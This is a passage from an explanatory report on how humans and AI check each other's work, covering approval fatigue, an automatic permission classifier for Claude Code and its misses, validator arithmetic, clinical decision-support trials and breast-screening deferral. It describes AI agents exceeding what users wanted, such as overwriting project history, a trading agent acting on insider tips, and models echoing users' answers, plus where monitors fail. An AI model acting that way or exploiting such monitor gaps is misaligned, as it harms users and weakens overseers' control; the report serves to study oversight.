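chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of cases)

If 1 per cent of prescriptions are wrong, the physician has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one error in the first 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If 0.1 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

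| Cases reviewed | Error rate 1% | Error rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

The first stage is good at exposing an AI that is often wrong. If 5 per cent of its prescriptions were wrong, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 100 patients without an error. But the first stage can easily miss rare mistakes. An AI that got 0.1 per cent of its prescriptions wrong would usually get through the first 100 patients without an error, and would then write about 50 wrong prescriptions for the next 50,000.

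Some harms also can't be seen at the moment of approval, such as a reaction that appears weeks later. If the company replaces the AI model, a good record with the old model may be little evidence of how the new one will perform. The weekly sample could reveal a large difference between them.

The restriction on what the AI may prescribe probably protects patients from rare but serious mistakes better than the first 100 approvals do. For example, the AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin pills, which treat severe acne but can cause serious birth defects. A patient who reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it, but 100 cases without a mistake would be a poor reason to stop checking in advance when a treatment's effects are irreversible.

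### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumed that the physician notices every error, but someone who has just approved 90 sound prescriptions may not read the next one closely. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to requests after approving many of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that approval fatigue undermines human oversight of agents as companies now design it. An agent's user has to supervise it while doing their own job. To judge each request properly, they must understand the step, remember the plan, know what the agent has already done and foresee what could go wrong. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them. Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation also weakens the skills that supervision requires.

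Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not prove that users approve requests out of fatigue, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. They had less to lose than most users because they were not working on their own projects. However, a quarter of real users'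 interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

One reply is to ask less often and at better moments. The users who refused only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. A plan arrives when it is still easy to change course, and it concerns the choices people understand best. Some of those rejections will have reflected taste rather than error, and an agent may not follow the plan a user approves. A sensible design would therefore ask about the plan and again before any step that is hard to reverse. To reduce automatic approvals, Mitchell and colleagues also propose deliberate pauses at important points, rotation of overseers and training in recognising fatigue.

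People can also review work in batches. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the finished changes in the morning. They can see each change as a whole and do not have to interrupt other work to approve a command. But batch review suits only work that people can undo, which rules out actions such as sending an email. It may also shift the fatigue to the morning. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agents' code slow to understand and had to reread it after each fix the agent made.

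A third option is to have another AI program check actions before they happen. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which Claude can read files and edit the current project freely, while the program examines riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. The program sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it to approve something. If the program blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

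In the experiment with paid testers, this program blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the program had let through. Adding the testers' judgment to the program's would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Anthropic both sells the product and ran the experiment, and the result applies to clearly dangerous commands rather than subtle ones.

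The program does worse on subtler cases. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the program missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The program is therefore weakest at determining what the person wants, which delegation is supposed to leave to people. Anthropic accepts that the automatic check may be worse than manual approval for anyone who actually reads every request, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

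## The case for having one party check the other's work

A program acts as a validator for Claude Code by checking the riskier actions Claude proposes. Supporters of this arrangement argue that two parties who make different mistakes should catch each other's. In the Stockholm comparison of head scans, for example, Aidoc's program found most of the bleeds that both human readers had missed.

The benefit depends on how well the checker does on the cases the producer gets wrong, which are often harder than average. Aidoc's program found 90 per cent of all the bleeds but only 71 per cent of those the first readers had missed. If both parties miss the same faint bleeds, a second look adds little. One AI model may therefore be a poor check on another. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially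 correlated. The larger, more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. A person is more likely to make different mistakes, unless they read the AI's answer first and adopt its error.

Checking work can also be much easier than producing it. Writing a program that draws an aircraft part takes skill, but a computer can quickly measure the finished shape and compare it with the specification. An engineer can then use a drawing from an AI they do not trust. Some other work is not much easier to check than to produce. To be sure that a draft report has not left out a bleed, a radiologist has to search the whole scan, which is most of the work of writing the report.

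### When a check helps

A validator can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and the validator corrects a share d of the wrong outputs but spoils a share f of the correct ones. The check reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all cases that the validator fixes, and the right side is the share that the validator spoils. Because a good AI is usually right, the validator has far more chances to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one. The table applies this to 1,000 decisions.

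| AI's errors | Share of errors corrected (d) | Share of correct outputs spoiled (f) | Fixed | Spoiled | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 3% | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 50 | 60% | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 60% | 1% | 6 | 9.9 | 13.9 |

A validator who catches 40 per cent of an AI's errors but wrongly changes 3 per cent of its good outputs can leave more errors than the AI made. A more careful validator could reduce the total by about 40 per cent. But if the AI improves until it makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the same careful validator would make the results worse.

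The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because d must be more than (1 − e)/e times f. That factor is 19 when the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 99 at 1 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent. The careful validator stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below about 1.6 per cent. In practice this may happen at a higher error rate, because a better AI's remaining errors are probably harder to spot.

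Defenders of checking can fairly object that the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, a validator who fixes 20 missed bleeds and adds 28.5 false alarms does much more good than harm. An organisation can also reduce f by limiting what the validator may do alone, for instance by requiring a second opinion before anyone overrides the AI. However, the condition leaves out the validator's time, which counts against checking. The careful validator in the second row removes 20.5 errors by checking 1,000 decisions, or about one error for every 49 checks.

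### What a sign-off guarantees

Organisations often know who approved a piece of work but not that person's d or f. Tan's framework for safety-critical engineering separates these two kinds of knowledge. It divides a project into small units of work and records for each one whether AI takes part, what check the output must pass and what that check guarantees.

If a sound automatic checker accepts a drawing, the drawing meets the written criteria. A human sign-off guarantees only that an authorised person accepted the work, and it is just as valid if that person looked at the drawing for only five seconds. In Tan's words, "Human authority does not imply human correctness." A complete record of the decision names the person, shows that they had the authority to decide, identifies what the AI contributed, and gives the reasons for it and the evidence consulted. Investigators can use this record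 to trace how a faulty part entered a design.

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. An AI wrote the program that drew the part, and the drawing passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough to trust. The workflow therefore withheld a pass and referred the question to an engineer. The engineer decided what to do next, but that decision could not supply the missing evidence.

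Automatic checks can also leave gaps in human review. Suppose a computer checks a drawing's dimensions and an engineer is told to review only "the rest". If a requirement isn't listed for either the computer or the engineer, it goes unchecked, even though the record shows a passed test and a signature.

Tan derives a formula for when an AI with an automatic or statistical check does at least as well as the process it replaces, but offers no such comparison for human approval. A sign-off record gives no upper limit on how often the reviewer accepts bad work, and reviewers who have seen the AI's draft may do worse than they would have without it.

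### Measuring the reviewers

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to include the reviewers' performance in the decision to deploy an AI agent. They work at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Their method, READY, assesses the agent and its reviewers as one system. In their main example, the system accepts the agent's confident answers and sends the others to a person. Its reliability is then:

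reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Suppose the system accepts 70 per cent of answers, of which 80 per cent are right, and people review the remaining 30 per cent. If the reviewers reach the right result 90 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of final answers are right. If they do so only 60 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 74 per cent. A company that needs 76 per cent accuracy could deploy the agent only with the more accurate reviewers.

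Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But to meet a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 29.6 per cent for Sonnet 5.

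Nobody reviewed those answers. The researchers assumed that reviewers would succeed 90 per cent of the time, so no system could be more than 90 per cent reliable, whatever the rule for review. READY makes this assumption explicit and calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system would still qualify, so a hospital could test whether its own clinicians reach it. If a company estimates its reviewers' success rate from a sample, the method also allows for the uncertainty in that estimate.

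A high success rate does not prove that the reviewers help. The validator in the first row of the table leaves 94.15 per cent of decisions right, but the AI alone gets 95 per cent right. An organisation has to compare its reviewers with the AI on the same cases, and ideally measure d and f separately, which it could do by mixing in outputs it already knows to be right or wrong. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands measured d, but not how often the testers would have blocked a safe command.

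Such measurements take many cases. Tan calculates that an organisation would need 299 accepted outputs in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of accepted outputs were wrong. For a limit of 0.1 per cent, it would need 2,995.

### When the AI checks the person

The AI can also check the human's work. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited an AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed that the child had a heart defect.

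Clinical officers, who train for three years and complete a supervised internship, provide much of Kenya's primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics, built Njeri's tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's notes, such as the diagnosis, the tool reviews everything written so far. A green mark means it found no problem. A yellow mark comes with advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

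*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

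By these figures, the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. With so many errors to fix, an AI validator can help even if it causes a fair number of new ones. d has to be only twice f when the error rate is one in three, compared with 19 times f when it is 5 per cent.

The result warrants caution. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were among the researchers. The physicians judged the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not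 statistically significant, and Penda got answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

A later trial made patients' health its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with effects ranging from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

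The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily miss a smaller improvement. A separate panel of Kenyan physicians again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and was more likely to judge those clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate.

### Why better notes may not mean better care

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in Nigeria to test whether care plans that look better on paper are better for the patient. At two clinics, 21 community health workers examined patients, drafted a care plan for each, and revised it after reading an AI's comments. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient. For 491 patients, the physician then rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing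 which was which.

The workers said the AI's comments were helpful, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The treatments fitted the laboratory test results no better than before.

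The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The workers followed about a third of all the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that would bring their plans closer to the physician's. In this experiment, the people with the final say did little to filter out the AI's bad advice.

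Part of the problem was that the AI had only the worker's notes. If a worker never asks about a symptom, the notes may give no sign that anything is missing. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its comments improved, but this closed only a small fraction of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'. Doctors who review notes lack the same information, which may be why they rate the AI's help more highly than doctors who have seen the patient.

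### Whether the AI should go first or second

An AI can act as an advisor, giving its opinion before a person answers, or as a validator, commenting on the finished answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 American doctors, who each worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Some saw the opinion of a customised GPT-4 before answering. Others answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then read the AI's opinion and a comparison of it with their own, and could then revise their answers. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale that covered the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

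| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

These are average scores, not shares of patients diagnosed correctly. Both ways of using the AI were clearly better than ordinary resources, but there was no statistically significant difference between the two, or between either of them and the AI alone. The AI's score is less certain than the others because it comes from 30 sampled responses and the paper gives it as 90 per cent in its summary but 87 per cent in its detailed results.

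When the AI acted as a validator, it improved doctors' answers more often than it made them worse. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors' scores rose in 52 cases after they read its opinion, fell in 12 and did not change in 83. Even so, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 per cent higher on these parts than doctors who saw it second.

One reason may be that the AI did not give a fully independent second opinion. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the doctor had pasted in both together. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent when it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this to language models' tendency to agree with their users. A designer could avoid the problem by giving the AI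 the doctor's answer only after it has given its own.

### Final authority and false alarms

In all of these studies, the person kept final authority. Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert but could leave their decision unchanged, and often did. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians who could see the alerts resolved hardly more of the problems than clinicians whose alerts Penda had hidden. Penda then coached the first group, praised those who used the tool well and showed each clinician how their record compared with their colleagues'. Their formal authority had not changed, but ignoring the AI now counted against them. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the other group.

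Clinicians who are free to ignore alerts can also ignore correct ones. In the later trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. The physicians considered 72 per cent of these responses unjustified. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with low oxygen levels who died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably.

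Giving the AI the final say would prevent clinicians from ignoring its good advice, but would also put all of its bad advice into practice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from the use of an earlier version of Penda's tool in 2024. In 118 visits, the clinician's original notes contained a risk to the patient that the final notes had fully removed. The AI made a harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. By number of cases, the tool did more good than harm, though this does not reflect how serious each risk was. Clinicians stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations, even though they made no changes to their notes in 62 per cent of visits.

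Penda's own audit of 100 cases from the earlier version had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8 per cent of cases contained harmful advice, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about one in 3,000. The two groups probably applied different standards, or the tool had changed between the reviews. Either way, an organisation's assessment of an AI validator depends heavily on who carries it out.

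A false alarm does direct harm if it leads the clinician to change a correct decision. Even if it doesn't, it takes time and makes the next alert easier to dismiss. Suppose a clinician is wrong in 5 per cent of 1,000 decisions, and an AI flags 80 per cent of the errors and 10 per cent of the correct decisions. The AI will raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so a clinician who learns from experience will expect alerts to be wrong.

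Penda had this problem during testing. The tool raised red alerts whenever a patient's history lacked details that Penda's clinicians did not normally record, so Penda relaxed the standard for patient histories. In another early version, acknowledging one alert could trigger a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which caused repeated, pointless pop-ups. Checks that ran only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory often came too late, because the clinician had usually explained the plan already and found it awkward to take back.

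It is unclear how much time the alerts add. The median visit in the 2025 study lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Raising the threshold for an alert would save time but leave more errors unflagged. The tool already missed many errors. The rating physicians found a diagnostic error in 21 per cent of visits where the tool's final mark for the diagnosis was green, compared with 46 per cent where it was red.

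## The case for giving each decision to whoever is likelier to be right

The advisor, assistant and validator arrangements all settle who does what before anyone has seen the case. If a radiologist has the final say, she has it on every scan, including those that a program reads better. Supporters of deferral think each decision should go to whoever is likelier to get that case right. If a program is better at finding small bleeds and the radiologist is better at reading scans blurred by a restless patient, each should decide those cases. The hospital would make fewer mistakes, and the radiologist would spend no time on scans where her reading adds nothing. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this view when they concluded that most chest X-rays should go either to the program or to an unaided radiologist.

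### When to send a case to a person

In selective prediction, the simplest form of deferral, the AI answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to a person. The threshold does not depend on how accurate that person is. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a scan and the threshold is 70 per cent. The scan goes to the radiologist even if she is right about such scans only half the time.

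Learning to defer adds the person's side of the comparison. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a program to allow for the strengths and biases of the person who takes over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treated "defer" as one more answer the program can give, and devised a training method that approaches the best possible rule as the data grow. That rule is to send case x to the person if:

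chance the person is right on x − cost of the person's time > chance the AI is right on x

The burden of a human reading has to be measured in the same units as the chances of being right. A hospital that would accept one extra error to spare its radiologists 50 readings counts each reading as 0.02 of an error. If the program has a 90 per cent chance of being right about a scan, the scan goes to a radiologist whose chance is 93 per cent, because 0.93 − 0.02 is more than 0.90, but not to one whose chance is 91 per cent. Where some errors do more damage than others, the rule can use expected harm instead of accuracy.

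Nobody knows these chances for a new case, so the router, the program that applies the rule, has to estimate them from past cases that both the person and the AI answered and whose correct answers are now known. Standard methods also assume that the person's ability stays the same, but Jain and colleagues object that it changes with practice and with the help the person gets.

### Opportunity, risk and ceiling

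How much a router could achieve depends on how often the person and the AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define three quantities for measuring this. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share in which the person is wrong and the AI is right. The ceiling is the accuracy of a perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it:

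ceiling = AI's accuracy + opportunity

A perfect router gives each decision to the person or the AI, whichever is right, so it fails only when both are wrong. Its accuracy exceeds the AI's by the share of cases that only the person gets right, and the person's by the share that only the AI gets right. Its lead over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of these shares. If the person and the AI are each right 80 per cent of the time, a perfect router adds nothing when they fail on the same cases, but is always right if they never fail on the same case.

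Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 questions of the kind people face when overseeing AI, such as whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. They recruited 416 raters online. At least three raters answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the people's answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same questions.

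| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3 per cent of questions and the people on 62.5 per cent. A perfect router, which would choose the correct answer whenever either had it, would have reached 78.0 per cent, nearly 13 points above the AI. Results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash were similar, with a perfect router reaching 76.6 per cent, a gain of 13.2 points over the AI.

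On some tasks, people and Sonnet tended to make different mistakes. In one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, while people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. When an AI trading agent had reported honestly on its use of inside information, Sonnet wrongly called the report deceptive in 31 cases that people judged correctly.

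People were also more useful partners for an AI than a second AI was. A perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have been right on 74.9 per cent of the held-out test questions, compared with 78 to 79 per cent for one choosing between people and either model. People were less accurate than either model, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models'.

These figures probably overstate the opportunity in ordinary work. Shi and colleagues chose tests on which a trial model scored below 70 per cent, and dropped others because AI made almost no errors on them. On one rejected test, finding hidden flaws in programs, the AI was right 95.8 per cent of the time, so the opportunity could not have exceeded 4.2 per cent. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Gemini 3 Flash was among the strongest models by the end of 2026. However, the raters were not specialists, and experts might have corrected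 more of the AI's errors.

### How little of the opportunity the routers captured

Shi and colleagues then tried to build routers that work without knowing the right answers. Some compared the AI's confidence with the people's. Others sent a question to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, or used both confidence scores to predict who would be right. The researchers tried 260 combinations of test, confidence measure, adjustment method, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported whichever router did best on the test questions, which favours the routers. Even so, the reported routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below giving every question to the better of the two parties.

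Across all 3,163 test questions, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided people was right 68.0 per cent of the time, about one point more than Sonnet alone. The highest possible accuracy from combining them was 79.1 per cent, so the rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain over Sonnet alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar result five months earlier with a wider range of questions, from graduate-level science to long reading passages. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9 per cent of the test questions correctly, and the majority vote of online raters was right on 49.9 per cent. The best combination reached 69.3 per cent. The 0.4-point gain could easily be due to chance, because the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

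In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The accuracy figures imply that the reverse happened on about 28 per cent. A router that handed random questions to people would therefore have spoiled about three correct answers for each error it fixed, compared with about 1.2 in the later study. The researchers' fitted rules sensibly left 93 to 99 per cent of questions with the AI, but as a result most of the errors that people could have fixed remained.

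Shi and colleagues found that help from the AI hardly changed raters' overall accuracy but made their mistakes more like the AI's, which left a router less to gain by choosing between them. They tested two kinds of help. One showed raters three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. The other split the question into smaller ones, filled in those on which the AI had high confidence, and left the rest to the rater. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent without help, 61.7 per cent with the list and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters were right 36.7 per cent of the time, but raters who saw its list were right only 20.6 per cent of the time. The list therefore reduced the share of all questions that Sonnet got wrong and raters got right from 12.7 per cent to about 7 per cent. The smaller questions similarly reduced how often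 raters corrected Gemini's errors.

In one of the trading reports, an AI agent that had bought shares after repeated tips from an insider told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer was "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet answered "deceptive" with low confidence, so a router would have sent the question to people. All three raters who saw Sonnet's list of suggestions also chose "deceptive", although the list included the correct answer. Sending the question to people would have fixed the error only if they had not seen the suggestions.

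Raters were not randomly assigned to conditions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the effect. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the effect, in which showing raters the AI's two most likely answers clearly helped on questions the AI got right but produced no significant gain on those it got wrong.

### Why confidence finds the wrong cases

Most routers rely on the AI's confidence, which they get by asking the AI how sure it is or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answer repeats. To be useful, this confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect AUROC is 1, and a coin toss would give 0.5.

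In Xu and colleagues' study, the best confidence measure reached 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 questions. On 306 questions about whether an AI was behaving deceptively, all 39 measures fell to about 0.5. In one of the deception tests, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40 per cent of the time but still highly confident. In the later study, the AI's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters was no better a guide, with an AUROC of 0.64.

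Asking a question repeatedly does not expose an error that the AI makes every time. On 39 questions in the unsafe robot tasks, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so the router that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer. People can also agree on a wrong answer. On some logic puzzles, two of the three raters answered "unknown" to every part, and their agreement outweighed a correct but less consistent answer from the AI.

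Calibration adjusts confidence scores to match how often the AI is right, but it cannot fix this. If an AI is right on 70 per cent of cases and reports 70 per cent confidence on every one, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a router cannot use them to tell one case from another.

Even a score that reliably detected the AI's errors would not be enough to apply the rule, because a question that is hard for the AI may be even harder for people. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where Sonnet's five attempts disagreed and either people or Sonnet, but not both, ended up right. On questions about the customs of different cultures, people were right in 33 cases and Sonnet in 17. On the reasoning puzzles, people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. Low confidence was therefore a good reason to ask a person about customs but a poor reason to ask one about the puzzles.

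Routers that learn from past answers can end up choosing the same side almost every time. One router that combined both confidence scores sent every question to Gemini and missed all 418 corrections that people could have made. The researchers also gave another AI model a list of the kinds of question that suit people, based on Xu and colleagues' findings, and asked it to choose who should answer. Its choices did no better on average than leaving every question to the AI. On 20 of the 54 logic puzzles in one set, its choice changed depending on whether its instructions included worked examples.

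Routing decisions by the AI's confidence has worked when the task was narrower. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed. Sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less went to people, who worked without help and decided by majority vote. Overall accuracy was 89.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone and 80.6 per cent for people alone. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing which ones worked best on the same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

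Jain and colleagues give two reasons for the success. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Before adopting a router, an organisation can test for both by having people and the AI answer the same sample of its own cases. Rishub Jain had already made the idea work once when he led the two later studies, which had disappointing results.

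### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for deferral comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although most women screened do not have cancer and breast radiologists are scarce. MASAI used an AI score to assign each mammogram to one radiologist or two, testing whether the score could pick out those that need a second reader.

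*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that, between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to the usual double reading or to screening with an AI program called Transpara. The program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

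Screening can miss cancers, so the researchers also followed the women for at least two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
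|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened, without a significant rise in false alarms. The extra cancers included 53 invasive ones, most of them small and not yet in the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of these were high-grade, the more dangerous kind, and detection of the lowest grade did not increase.

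The result for missed cancers is less certain. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20 per cent would be acceptable, and the trial met that standard. This is good evidence that replacing most second readings with AI did not make screening much worse, but it does not prove that fewer cancers were missed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

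The AI in MASAI advised radiologists as well as routing cases. Radiologists could see the risk score, and for scores of 8 and above they could turn on marks showing suspicious areas once they had read the image themselves. For the riskiest 1 per cent of mammograms, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The marks may account for many of the extra cancers detected. The saving in work is easier to attribute to routing, because the score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

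Other trials used AI in different ways and had smaller gains. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Swedish study in which one radiologist and an AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, though the difference could be due to chance. In a Korean study in which only one radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection by about 14 per cent. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI-assisted reading in Denmark's capital region found one more cancer per 1,000 women while reducing readings by a third and recalls by a fifth.

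MASAI had an easier routing problem than the complementarity studies. Its router handled one kind of image and one question, and only had to decide which mammograms were worth the time of a second reading. A bad choice also did less harm, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms by itself would save more work, but MASAI is not evidence that this would be safe.

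### Reasons for authority other than accuracy

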